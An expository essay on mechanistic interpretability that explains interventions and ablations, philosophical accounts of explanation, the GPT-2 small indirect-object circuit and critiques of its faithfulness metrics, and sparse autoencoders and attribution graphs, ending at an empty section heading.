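# What counts as a good explanation of a neural network's causal structure, and what existing explanations have in common

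## Networks as causal systems and what can be asked about them

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. A training procedure sets these numbers by starting from random values and making small changes until the network's outputs fit a body of examples. The finished network may translate, write programs or recognise faces, but the people who trained it usually cannot say how. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by studying the computation inside the network.

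Neural network researchers have an advantage over biologists because they can read every number inside the network, change any of them, and run it again. They still disagree about what counts as an explanation, and an explanation that meets one standard can fail another. Some want a list of the responsible parts, and some want an algorithm. Others want a proof, a general principle, or the ability to change the network's behaviour on purpose.

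### What a transformer computes

Most large language models today are transformers. A transformer receives a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers), and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Every number or vector it computes along the way is an *activation*. Activations change with each input, whereas the parameters stay fixed after training.

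A layer has two kinds of components. An *attention head* copies information from some positions in the text to others. At each position, it assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones, takes a weighted average of transformed copies of their vectors, and adds the result to the vector at the current position. In "The managers who met the client", for example, a head could carry the information that the subject is plural to the last position, where the model has to produce a verb. A *feed-forward layer* processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each of the resulting numbers (the layer's neurons), multiplies by a second matrix, and adds the result to the original vector.

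Each component adds its output to the vector rather than overwriting it. Suppose a vector r enters a layer whose heads output a₁, …, aₖ. The feed-forward layer reads r + a₁ + … + aₖ and outputs m, and the vector leaves the layer as r + a₁ + … + aₖ + m. (Most transformers also rescale the vector before each component reads it, but the outputs are still added in the same way.) This running sum is the *residual stream*. After the last layer, the network converts the sum at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. An early head can therefore affect the output by many routes, either directly, because its contribution stays in the sum, or through any later component that reads the sum.

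A network is easy to draw as a causal graph, with a node for each activation and arrows from it to every quantity the network computes from it. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) calls neural networks complete causal graphs because the graph fully accounts for how any input turns into an output. In medicine or economics, a hidden common cause may lie outside the measured variables, but a network's graph leaves no variables out. A network's *causal structure* consists of which internal quantities affect which others, and how altering them would change the output.

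### Interventions

An *intervention* sets an internal quantity to a chosen value and runs the rest of the network as usual. Mueller illustrates the most common kind with subject-verb agreement. A researcher runs the model on "The managers", where "are" is a correct continuation, and stores the activation of one component. Then she runs it on "The manager", replaces the same component's activation with the stored value, and measures how far the scores shift from "is" towards "are". This shift is the component's indirect effect on the output. Replacing an activation with the value it takes on a different input is an *interchange intervention*, which much of the literature calls activation patching.

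An *ablation* removes a component's contribution by replacing it with zero, its average over many texts, or its value on an unrelated input. The choice matters because zero may be a value that the component never takes in normal use, and the same can be true of the average. Mueller repeats an example of Neel Nanda's in which the joint activations of two neurons lie on a circle, so their mean is at the centre, a point that no input produces. The rest of the network then receives values that never occurred in training, and a change in the output may reflect those unfamiliar values more than the component's usual role.

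### Two networks small enough to work by hand

Suppose two networks each have one input x, which is 0 or 1, and two hidden units that copy it, so h1 = x and h2 = x. In the *copying network*, the output is y = h1. In the *max network*, it is y = max(h1, h2), the larger of the two. Without interventions, y = x in both networks, but intervening on a hidden unit can make their outputs differ.

| Input | Intervention | Output of the copying network | Output of the max network |
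|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | none | 1 | 1 |
| x = 1 | set h1 to 0 | 0 | 1 |
| x = 1 | set h2 to 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x = 1 | set both to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x = 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| x = 0 | set h1 to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x = 0 | set h2 to 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the copying network, both units predict the output without error, but only h1 causes it. A researcher who looked only at correlations would rate them equally. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang et al., 2026) describes earlier interpretability work as prone to this mistake. Researchers who could recover a property from a network's activations were tempted to conclude that the network used it. The paper cites experiments in which language models encoded linguistic properties that their task did not require.

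In the max network, h1 and h2 produce the output together, yet removing either one at x = 1 changes nothing. A search that ablates one component at a time would therefore miss both. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and Mueller uses their standard example, in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock would have been enough to shatter it, so the shattering depends on neither throw alone. Ablating both units reveals the dependence, but a real network has too many combinations of components to test them all. Activating one unit at a time takes fewer tests, and at x = 0 switching on either unit switches on the output. Mueller therefore recommends injecting activations as well as removing them. Injection can also miss causes. If the output were min(h1, h2), the smaller of the two, removing either unit at x = 1 would change the output, but injecting one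 at a time at x = 0 would not.

We know less about how often real networks contain such cases. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. But a related effect is well documented. Some attention heads contribute little until a researcher ablates another head, and then take over its function, so ablation identifies the working head but misses the backup.

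Dependence also doesn't always carry along a chain. In an example of Ned Hall's, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker ducks, and the hiker lives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the survival doesn't depend on the boulder, because the hiker would have lived without it. Similarly, a component of a network can affect an important intermediate step and show no effect on the output. Mueller found something like this in Pythia 70M, a small language model. An earlier analysis of how the model continues numbered lists had found a *feature* (a direction in activation space that seems to represent some property) for the next item in a sequence, but had found nothing feeding into it. When Mueller reran the search to explain that feature's activation instead of the predicted token, it revealed a chain from features for particular numbers to features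 for sequences of numbers and then to features for increasing sequences.

Even a real effect doesn't by itself show what the component does. Hu and colleagues give an example from neuroscience. Suddenly silencing a certain brain region in a zebra finch disrupts its song immediately, while a permanent lesion there causes a deficit from which the bird recovers. The sudden silencing had disturbed circuits downstream, so the disrupted song was poor evidence of what the region itself does.

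### What is to be explained

Philosophers call the thing to be explained the *explanandum* and whatever explains it the *explanans*. Räz (2024) argues in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* that requests for interpretability become clearer once we state both. We could ask at least the following questions about a model that makes verbs agree with their subjects.

| What is sought | Example question |
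|---|---|
| A contrast between outputs | Why did the model continue "The managers" with "are" rather than "is"? |
| The responsible parts | Which heads and feed-forward layers make verbs agree with their subjects? |
| The algorithm | Does the model find the subject and copy its number, or go by the nearest noun? |
| What a state represents | Does this direction in activation space stand for a plural subject? |
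| The origin in training | Why did training produce these parts and not some other arrangement? |
| A general law | Which principle predicts that networks trained on such text will handle agreement in this way? |

Contrast narrows a question. Räz's example is "Why did Adam eat the apple?" If the stress is on *Adam*, a good answer is that nobody else was there. If it is on *apple*, a good answer is that there was also pie, but Adam is watching his diet. Interchange interventions build in a similar contrast. Swapping activations between "The manager" and "The managers" picks out components that respond to grammatical number, but not those that make a verb likely in the first place, since these do the same on both inputs. Räz does not think that every explanation needs a contrast. One can simply ask why a person received a certain prediction, and a simple enough model may allow a full answer.

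*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats finding the parts and finding the algorithm as separate phases. The first phase finds a minimal piece of the network that is responsible for a behaviour, and the second interprets what that piece computes. Knowing the parts is not enough to determine the algorithm. In the max network the parts are h1 and h2, and "take the larger" fits every row of the table, but so does "add the two and cap the sum at 1". The two algorithms give different results only at values such as h1 = h2 = 0.5, which no input produces. The theory of causal abstraction is an attempt to define exactly when a network carries out a given algorithm.

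The word "feature" can cause confusion in questions about representation. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that researchers use it both for something inside the network, such as a neuron or a direction, and for the property in the world that it stands for. Philosophers call the first a representation's *vehicle* and the second its *content*. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adopt three criteria from Jacqueline Harding for when a vehicle has a given content. First, the activations must carry information about the property. Second, the network must use that information, so that removing it hurts performance. Third, misrepresentation must be possible. Patching activations from an input that has the property into a run on an input that lacks it should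 make the network more likely to treat the second input as if it had the property. In the copying network, h2 carries the information but fails the test of use. In the max network, neither unit passes that test on its own, but the two together do.

According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), interpretability research has generally prioritized describing what networks have learned over explaining how and why training forms it. The paper also describes this research as still largely qualitative, with few compact mathematical principles.

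Questions about a network also differ in scope. They can be about a single output or about the function that the model computes over many inputs. A single output can always be explained completely by listing every operation that the network performed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the straightforward explanation and note that it amounts to a formal proof that the network gives that output. However, it is as long as the computation and covers no other input. Researchers mostly want to explain a *target behaviour*, which is a specific pattern across inputs, so they need a shorter explanation that still holds on cases they have not examined.

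When someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, the image model CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Highlighting the label as the influential part of the picture explains that one output. Kästner and Crook point out in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* that it does not explain why CLIP relied on the label rather than the fruit. Researchers who studied the model's internals found neurons that respond to both images and text, which made the whole pattern of errors predictable.

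### Accounts of explanation from philosophy

The argument about networks draws on an older one about science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* credits Carl Hempel with the most detailed and influential statement of the view that to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws and particular conditions. The copying network shows why philosophers became dissatisfied with this view. On every ordinary run y equals h2, so we can deduce y = 1 from that regularity and h2 = 1. The deduction is valid, but it doesn't explain why y = 1, because h2 has no influence on y. A defender could reply that the regularity isn't a genuine law because it breaks under intervention, but this reply already relies on the idea of causation.

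In a 1984 book, Wesley Salmon held that an explanation traces the continuous causal processes, and the interactions between them, that led to an event. Woodward, in *The Causal Mechanical Model of Explanation*, judged the book the most interesting general treatment of explanation since Hempel's. A later version of Salmon's account identifies these processes by the conserved quantities they carry, such as energy. Mueller asks what the conserved quantity would be in a transformer and leaves the question open.

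James Woodward's theory suits networks better. It holds that an explanation answers "what if things had been different?" questions by showing how the thing explained would change under interventions on its causes. In a network, we can test this directly by overwriting activations. Simple versions of the idea fail on the max network. For instance, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Scientific Explanation* sketches a condition that the effect would not have occurred without the cause, but restricts it to cases with a single causal path and no back-up causes. Woodward's fuller account lets us hold other variables fixed while changing the candidate cause, so we can find that y follows h1 when h2 is held at 0.

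The new mechanists, a group of philosophers that includes William Bechtel and Carl Craver, want an explanation to describe a mechanism as well as show dependence. Rabiza summarises their account in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable AI). A mechanism consists of parts, their activities, and an organisation through which they jointly produce the phenomenon. Each part may itself be a mechanism, and the analysis stops at components the discipline finds unproblematic. A mechanistic explanation of the heart, for example, would describe how its chambers, valves and muscle work in sequence, in addition to showing that the heart stops when a valve fails.

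Philip Kitcher argued that a theory explains by unification, that is, by deriving many different phenomena from the same few patterns of argument. By this standard, an account of one network's agreement circuit would explain little until the same pattern also covered other tasks or models.

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which a system can be explained. The *computational* level describes what the system computes and why, the *algorithmic* level describes the representations and steps it uses, and the *implementation* level describes what physically carries them out. For example, a cash register adds numbers (computational) by working digit by digit and carrying (algorithmic), using gears or chips (implementation). Ayonrinde and Jaburi remark that for neural networks, people know essentially everything at the implementation level, the matrix multiplications, but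 lack explanations at the other two levels.

### Mechanistic explanation applied to networks

Kästner and Crook adopt the mechanists' account almost unchanged. They criticise much of explainable AI for its divide-and-conquer strategy of building separate tools for separate audiences and contexts. Such a tool may show which features of an input mattered to one decision, but they think no number of these results would explain how the system works as a whole. Once an AI system is complex enough, they argue, researchers should study it as life scientists study an organism, by breaking its behaviour into sub-functions (decomposition), assigning each to a part of the system (localisation), and building the system up again from what they have learned (recomposition).

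Their main case is the work of Chris Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, an image classifier. The team grouped the neurons of the first five convolutional layers by what they respond to, and traced the connections leading to the curve detectors. Simple edge-like filters combine into detectors for rough lines, then lines, early curves and finally curves. To rule out that the curve detectors responded only to particular curved objects, the team tested them on synthetic images and found that they responded to curves whatever the fill or colour. One member then set the weights of an artificial curve detector by hand, following the same plan, and it responded to test images much as the original did. The circuit involves around 50,000 parameters.

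The hand-built copy makes this case strong, because a wrong account of the circuit would probably not have produced a working copy. But the case covers only one function in the early layers of an image model, and Kästner and Crook explain that the architecture of such models mirrors the way pictures build up from simple shapes. It is mostly still undemonstrated that such findings can lead to an understanding of "how AI systems work as a whole." They respond to the objection that a model like GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, is hopelessly complex by arguing that recurring patterns within a network reduce the complexity and that useful explanations need not go down to single parameters. They admit that the work is slow and expensive, and perhaps worth doing only where the stakes are high.

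Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw a stricter boundary. For them an explanation counts as mechanistic interpretability at all only if it meets four conditions.

- It is *model-level*. It concerns the network, which returns a probability for each possible next token, and leaves aside the surrounding software that samples text, calls tools or combines several models.
- It is *ontic*, meaning that it refers to real entities. "The aether pushed the bottle and the bottle pushed the pen off the desk" gives a chain of causes and fails all the same, because there is no aether.
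- It is *causal-mechanistic*: it goes from cause to effect step by step, without gaps. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten atoms" names real things and no steps. "Metals expand when heated" cites a law, where a mechanistic explanation would describe atoms that vibrate harder and move apart.
- It is *falsifiable*. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not define this separately; on Karl Popper's familiar usage, some possible observation would have to count against it.

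By this standard, an answer that only cites a general law is not a mechanistic explanation, even if it is useful. Neither is a reading of the reasoning that a chatbot writes out before its answer, which they place at the level of the whole system. They don't use the label to judge an explanation's worth, and they concede that the restriction to models is an accident of the field's history. Their conditions also don't rank the explanations that qualify, which they do elsewhere with a list of explanatory virtues.

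The conditions rest on Ayonrinde and Jaburi's claim that a trained network that generalises already contains an explanation of its behaviour, in the form of computations over its learned representations. They call the idealised version the *ur-explanation* and say that the researcher's task is to extract it. They adapt Hilary Putnam's argument for believing in the entities of physics, which is that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were nowhere near true. Networks also predict new cases extraordinarily well, and they argue that this would be a miracle if the networks' internal structure corresponded to nothing in the world. They apply the same argument to the researcher's own explanation, which they say probably matches the ur-explanation if it keeps predicting the activations at every layer.

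A network's success on new cases is good evidence that its internals track some structure in the data. It is much weaker evidence that this structure amounts to one explanation, which is what Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude. They accept that some behaviour may come from memorised answers or "bags of faulty heuristics", and Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has a single true decomposition.

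Their definition of *explanatory faithfulness* also needs care, because a false causal claim can satisfy it. They write that an explanation is faithful to the extent that the activations it gives match the network's own at each layer on the data in question. This is stricter than matching outputs. But suppose someone claims that the copying network takes its output from h2. The claim implies h1 = h2 = y = x, so every activation matches even though the claim is false, and only an intervention reveals the error. Elsewhere they also require that the explanation share the network's causal structure and that the activations pass Harding's tests, which rules out the false claim.

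An explanation inside the network would be of little use to people who could not understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the conjecture that people can understand such explanations the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They offer no argument that it is true, and it might not be, since a network might depend on concepts that can't be translated into human terms. Kästner and Crook see little reason to expect concepts that alien. Biologists invented new concepts when they had none for what they found, and Olah's group has already had to do the same.

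## First view: name the parts that produce the behaviour

Many researchers explain a behaviour by identifying a subset of the network's parts and connections that they claim produces it, and working out what each part does. They call this subset a *circuit*.

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) argued for explaining a network through its parts. They claimed that networks consist of features, that weights connect these features into circuits, and that people can study both rigorously, though they called these claims speculative. They chose to work on a small scale because it makes explanations easier to test. A whole network is so complicated that it is hard to say anything about its behaviour that is both interesting and reliably true. Errors are easier to detect in an account of a circuit, because anyone who understands the circuit should be able to predict what will change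 when they edit its weights. They accepted that a statement about a circuit covers much less than a statement about the model, but hoped that with enough effort researchers could break statements about models down into statements about circuits.

One example is a circuit for dog heads in the image classifier InceptionV1. Over several layers, the circuit keeps separate pathways for heads facing left and heads facing right. Each pathway inhibits the other, and later neurons respond to heads facing either way. The separate pathways surprised the people who found them, because the network could have used a cruder detector for any jumble of eyes, fur and snout.

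InceptionV1 also contains a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues call such neurons *polysemantic*. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections, and researchers can't consider them one at a time. Olah and colleagues suspected that polysemantic neurons result from *superposition*, in which a network spreads a feature over many neurons so that it can hold more features than it has neurons. In language models, some researchers deal with this by using larger parts, such as whole attention heads. Others learn a new set of parts from the activations, or train the model so that its own parts are easier to read.

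### A circuit for indirect object identification

The best-known circuit in a language model is made of attention heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. A simple algorithm would find it by collecting the names, discarding any that occur twice, and outputting the remaining name.

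Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects. They measured the *logit difference*, the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. Across 100,000 sentences it averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name. The model preferred the right name in 99.3% of cases.

"Interpretability in the Wild" removes an attention head by replacing its output with its average over sentences that use the same template but contain three different names, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Anna gave a drink to". Because these sentences share the same grammar, the average still carries the information that a name belongs at a certain place, but not which name occurs twice in the original sentence.

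They searched backwards from the output. At each step they wanted to know which heads affect a given *receiver* directly, without going through other heads, and for this they introduced *path patching*:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on its three-name counterpart, and store all the activations.
2. Run the original sentence again, giving the head under study its output from the counterpart. Hold every other head at its original output, let the feed-forward layers recompute, and record what reaches the receiver.
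3. Run the original sentence once more, changing only what reaches the receiver, and measure how far the logit difference falls.

The first receiver was the output. Three heads in layers 9 and 10 contributed strongly to the right answer. At the final word, "to", they gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59. Wang and colleagues suspected that these heads copy whatever name they attend to, and checked this by simulating a head that attended perfectly to a given name. The name was among the five highest-ranked tokens over 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. They called these heads *name movers*. Two other heads behaved similarly but lowered the name's logit. These *negative name movers* may make the model less confident, which would reduce its training loss when it is wrong, but Wang and colleagues offered this only as speculation.

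A head computes a *query* vector at its current position and a *key* vector at each position it can copy from. It gives more weight to positions whose keys match the query, and the vector it copies from each position is the *value*. To find out why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John", Wang and colleagues used path patching into the name movers' queries. They found four heads in layers 7 and 8 that steer the name movers away from "John", and called them *S-inhibition heads*, where S stands for the subject. These heads attend to the second "John" and pass on two signals, the name itself and the position where it first occurred.

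To separate the effects of the position and name signals, the researchers took the S-inhibition heads' outputs from altered sentences and patched them into the original run. The position signal mattered more. Inverting it lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model now preferred "John", while replacing the real name with a random one lowered it only to 2.45. Inverting both signals lowered it to −3.16.

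Tracing back further, the researchers asked what the S-inhibition heads copy from the second "John". Some heads active there, which they called *duplicate token heads*, attend to the first "John". Others, called *induction heads*, attend to the word after it, "went". Induction heads were already known for continuing repeated text by predicting B after A B … A. They rely on *previous token heads*, which copy information about the first "John" onto "went". Changing the position information in the outputs of the duplicate token and induction heads had at least 88% of the effect of changing it in the S-inhibition heads. Changing the name while keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect.

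As a last check, the researchers removed all three name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They added eight of these *backup name movers* to the circuit, using a cutoff they describe as arbitrary. Only four of the eight closely resemble the regular name movers. The backups may exist because of dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network and so encourages redundancy, but the researchers did not test this.

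| Class | Number of heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" onto "went" |
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", attend to "went" and give a similar signal |
| S-inhibition | 4 | At "to", pass on this signal and turn the name movers away from "John" |
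| Name mover | 3 | At "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | At "to", attend to names and lower their logits |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over when the name movers are missing |

The 26 heads account for 1.1% of the model's (head, token position) pairs. When Wang and colleagues removed all the other heads, the logit difference was still 87% of the full model's.

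The study left all the feed-forward layers in place, so this figure doesn't mean that 26 heads can do the task alone. Removing any one feed-forward layer after the first did little damage, but removing all of those layers together brought the logit difference down to −1.1. The circuit therefore shows how information about the names moves between positions, but not what the feed-forward layers do to that information.

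### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for a circuit. Let M be the whole model, C the circuit, and F(C) the average logit difference when only the parts in C are intact. C∖K means C without the parts in K.

- **Faithfulness**: |F(M) − F(C)| should be small. The circuit should do the task about as well as the model.
- **Completeness**: for every subset K of C, |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small. The circuit and the model should respond alike when both lose the same parts.
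- **Minimality**: for every part v of C, there should be a set K of other parts in C for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large. Each part should matter, at least once certain others are gone.

The max network from the previous section shows why faithfulness isn't enough. Its output is the larger of h1 and h2, which both copy the input. We add a third unit, h3, which also copies the input but doesn't affect the output. We define F as the output at x = 1, and we remove a unit by setting it to 0.

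| Proposed circuit | Faithful? | Complete? | Minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | Yes | No: after losing h1 the circuit gives 0, but the model still gives 1 | Yes |
| h1 and h2 | Yes | Yes | Yes: either unit matters once the other is gone |
| h1, h2 and h3 | Yes | Yes | No: removing h3 never changes the output |

A circuit can therefore be complete or minimal without being both. The minimality criterion includes the set K to avoid excluding redundant parts such as h1 and h2, which seem unnecessary when removed one at a time.

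The circuit in GPT-2 small does well on faithfulness, with a gap of 0.46 out of an original logit difference of 3.56. It also passes the minimality test, although a few backup heads barely pass, changing the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value. It fails on completeness. There are too many subsets to test them all, so Wang and colleagues sampled some at random, tried each class of heads, and ran a search that added heads one at a time to make the mismatch as large as possible. The random sets and the classes gave small mismatches, but the search found a mismatch of 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The sets it found mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not say what the circuit was missing.

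They also compared a simpler circuit without any negative or backup name movers. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, so by that measure it did at least as well as the full circuit, but random sampling was enough to show that it was incomplete. The reason to include the backup heads is therefore completeness, and a researcher who reported only faithfulness would have had no reason to look for them.

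Wang and colleagues also supported their explanation by testing a prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating the other name as well should confuse it. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" after the sentence that introduces both people and before the one in which John gives something away. The model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, so adding a sentence was not enough to cause the errors. They admitted that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

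### How the score depends on the test

The figure of 87% comes from one way of removing the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit in other ways that seemed just as reasonable. They varied three choices:

- whether to ablate whole components or only *edges*, the connections between particular components
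- whether to use an average activation or one from a single other sentence
- whether to leave the circuit's heads intact at every word or only at the words where the circuit uses them

Ablating edges gave much higher scores than ablating components. Some combinations scored above 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did, and others scored below 0%. Miller and colleagues were most concerned about the version with edges and specific positions, because it best matches Wang and colleagues' hypothesis. Its median score was well over 100%. They thought Wang and colleagues might have chosen different edges after seeing such scores.

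The percentage of the model's behaviour that a circuit recovers also depends on whether we average before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. If we average first, the circuit recovers 3.5 out of 4.1, or 85%. If we calculate the percentages first, they are 75% and 500%, which average to 288%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues got substantially higher percentages when they averaged last. They also found that scores varied widely between sentences, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matches the model on average, but on many individual sentences its logit difference is too high or too low.

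Miller and colleagues argue that no single kind of ablation is best. Their example is a tiny transformer that a program called Tracr compiled from code, so its true algorithm is known. At each position, the transformer outputs the proportion of tokens so far that are the letter x. One of its edges carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Setting this edge to zero destroys the information and makes the output wrong, but replacing the edge's value with its value on another input changes nothing. The edge therefore belongs in the circuit only under the first test. Three automatic search methods had seemed to miss parts of the true circuit in this model and in a similar one, but all three recovered it perfectly once the researchers defined the true circuit with the kind of ablation that the methods used.

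Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation is part of the question being asked. For GPT-2 small, they recommend zero ablation for including the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation for studying only how it picks the right name. This removes the contradiction between many of the scores, but it also means that "the circuit for indirect object identification" is an incomplete description without saying which differences between inputs the circuit is supposed to explain.

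### Stricter tests, and inputs where the circuit fails

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turns the criteria into statistical tests and applies them to six published circuits. The *equivalence* test counts how often the circuit outscores the model, which should be about half the time. The *independence* test removes the circuit and checks that the remaining network's score is statistically independent of the model's. The *minimality* test removes one edge of the circuit at a time and compares the change with the effect of removing an edge from a random path added to the circuit.

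| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits compiled from known programs | pass | pass | pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence, in a toy transformer | fail | pass | pass |
| Naming the next variable in Python documentation, in a toy transformer | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object identification, in GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |
| Completing a date range with a later year, in GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |

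These tests are strict. The equivalence test doesn't account for the size of a difference. A circuit that scores slightly below the model on every sentence fails, but one that scores far too high on half the sentences and far too low on the rest could pass. The minimality test leaves all the other parts in place when it checks one part, so it counts redundant parts as unnecessary. Wang and colleagues deliberately included eight backup heads in their circuit, which probably explains some of its failure on this test. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the circuit's edges without much effect on its faithfulness.

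They also ran less strict tests, which show that the circuit is far from arbitrary. It matched the model better than random circuits 90% of the model's size. Removing it did more damage than removing random circuits of its own size, whether those came from the rest of the model or from all of it. Oddly, when the researchers replaced activations with ones from altered sentences, knocking out the entire model did less damage than knocking out the circuit alone. This did not happen when they set the activations to zero instead. They concluded that the damage done by removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

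An average can also hide the inputs on which a circuit is wrong. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looked for the inputs on which a circuit's behaviour differs most from the model's. It tested the circuits for indirect objects, later years and Python documentation, and found failures on inputs that look harmless. These cases would matter more than the average for a safety measure built on a circuit, because an attacker could look for them too. The paper also suggests using the worst cases in the automatic search for circuits, to improve the circuits it finds.

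A full account of the behaviour would also have to explain the model's own mistakes, which are different from the circuit's failures to match the model. Wang and colleagues mostly explain how the model succeeds. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) looks at the model's mistakes, and reports that GPT-2 small got 79.7% of the paper's test prompts right. Wang and colleagues' figure of 99.3% counts only how often the model scored the right name above the wrong one on their own templates.

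### From heads to learned features

An attention head is a convenient part to name because the architecture already separates it from the other heads. But a single head may have several functions, and the neurons in the feed-forward layers are often polysemantic. Researchers therefore began to learn new parts from the activations.

The standard tool is a *sparse autoencoder*, a small extra network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. It turns the activation vector **a** into a much longer vector of feature activations **f**, and uses these to reconstruct the original:

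**f** = ReLU(W₁**a** + **b**₁)  **â** = W₂**f** + **b**₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W₂ is a feature's direction. Training minimises ‖**a** − **â**‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …). The first term penalises the difference between **a** and its reconstruction **â**, and the second, weighted by λ, keeps most features at zero. Researchers then label each feature by reading the texts on which it is active. They hope that each feature has one meaning even where the neurons have several.

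Building a circuit from better parts doesn't settle how to measure its faithfulness. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) builds circuits of sparse features for sentences whose opening words allow more than one reading. It measures faithfulness as a normalised ratio of the circuit's score to the model's, where 1 is a perfect match. The results ranged from 0.07 to 3.48. The lowest suggests that the circuit needs many more features. The highest probably means that the circuit left out features that lower the score, much as a circuit for indirect objects could score too high if it left out the negative name movers.

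### Replacement models and attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one place in a network, but it doesn't show how the network computes one feature from another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a *replacement model*, in which more readable components called *transcoders* stand in for the feed-forward layers. A transcoder learns to predict a feed-forward layer's output from that layer's input using sparse features, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs its own input. In the *cross-layer* version, a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones, so a chain that would otherwise repeat the same feature across layers becomes a single step.

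To turn the replacement model into an *attribution graph* for a particular prompt, the researchers fix the original model's attention weights, and the factors by which it rescales its vectors, at their values on that prompt. They also add *error nodes*, which supply the difference between the transcoders' output and the real output. Every effect of one feature on another is then linear, equal to the first feature's activation multiplied by a constant for that prompt. Arrows in the graph represent these effects, running from the input tokens, features and error nodes to later features and the output logits. Because the raw graph is very large, the researchers remove the weaker parts and group similar features by hand into *supernodes*, such as one for all the features related to Texas.

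The method was developed on an 18-layer model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. In one example the model adds 36 and 59. The graph for this sum contains two paths. In one, features for the rough size of each number lead to features for a sum of around 92. In the other, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for a sum ending in 5. The model answers 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, which does not appear in the graph.

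The graph is only a hypothesis about the original model, because the replacement could reach the same output in another way. To test it, the researchers suppress, activate or swap a group of features in the original model and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. If the account of 36 + 59 is right, suppressing the features for the last digit should make that digit wrong but leave the answer in roughly the right range. A successful test supports the arrows it covers. It doesn't show that the graph is complete, and the error nodes mark computation that nobody has explained.

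The method's largest gap is attention. It fixes the attention weights, so a graph can show what a head carried from one word to another but not why the head attended to the first. In the circuit for indirect objects, that reason is the main part of the explanation, because the S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name movers attend. An attribution graph of the same sentence could show "Mary" moving to the end without explaining why it was "Mary" and not "John". Graphs are also difficult to read when a feature's role is to prevent an output. According to a summary by Knowledge Atlas, only about a quarter of prompts gave satisfying insight, so the published examples shouldn't be taken as typical.

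Anthropic has released tools that let others examine these graphs, along with some graphs it had not yet analysed. *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes the library. A follow-up by Kamath and colleagues traces effects through the queries and keys to explain attention as well. It makes progress, but usually doesn't yield simple circuits, because the relevant computation is spread over many heads.

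### Training a model to have small circuits

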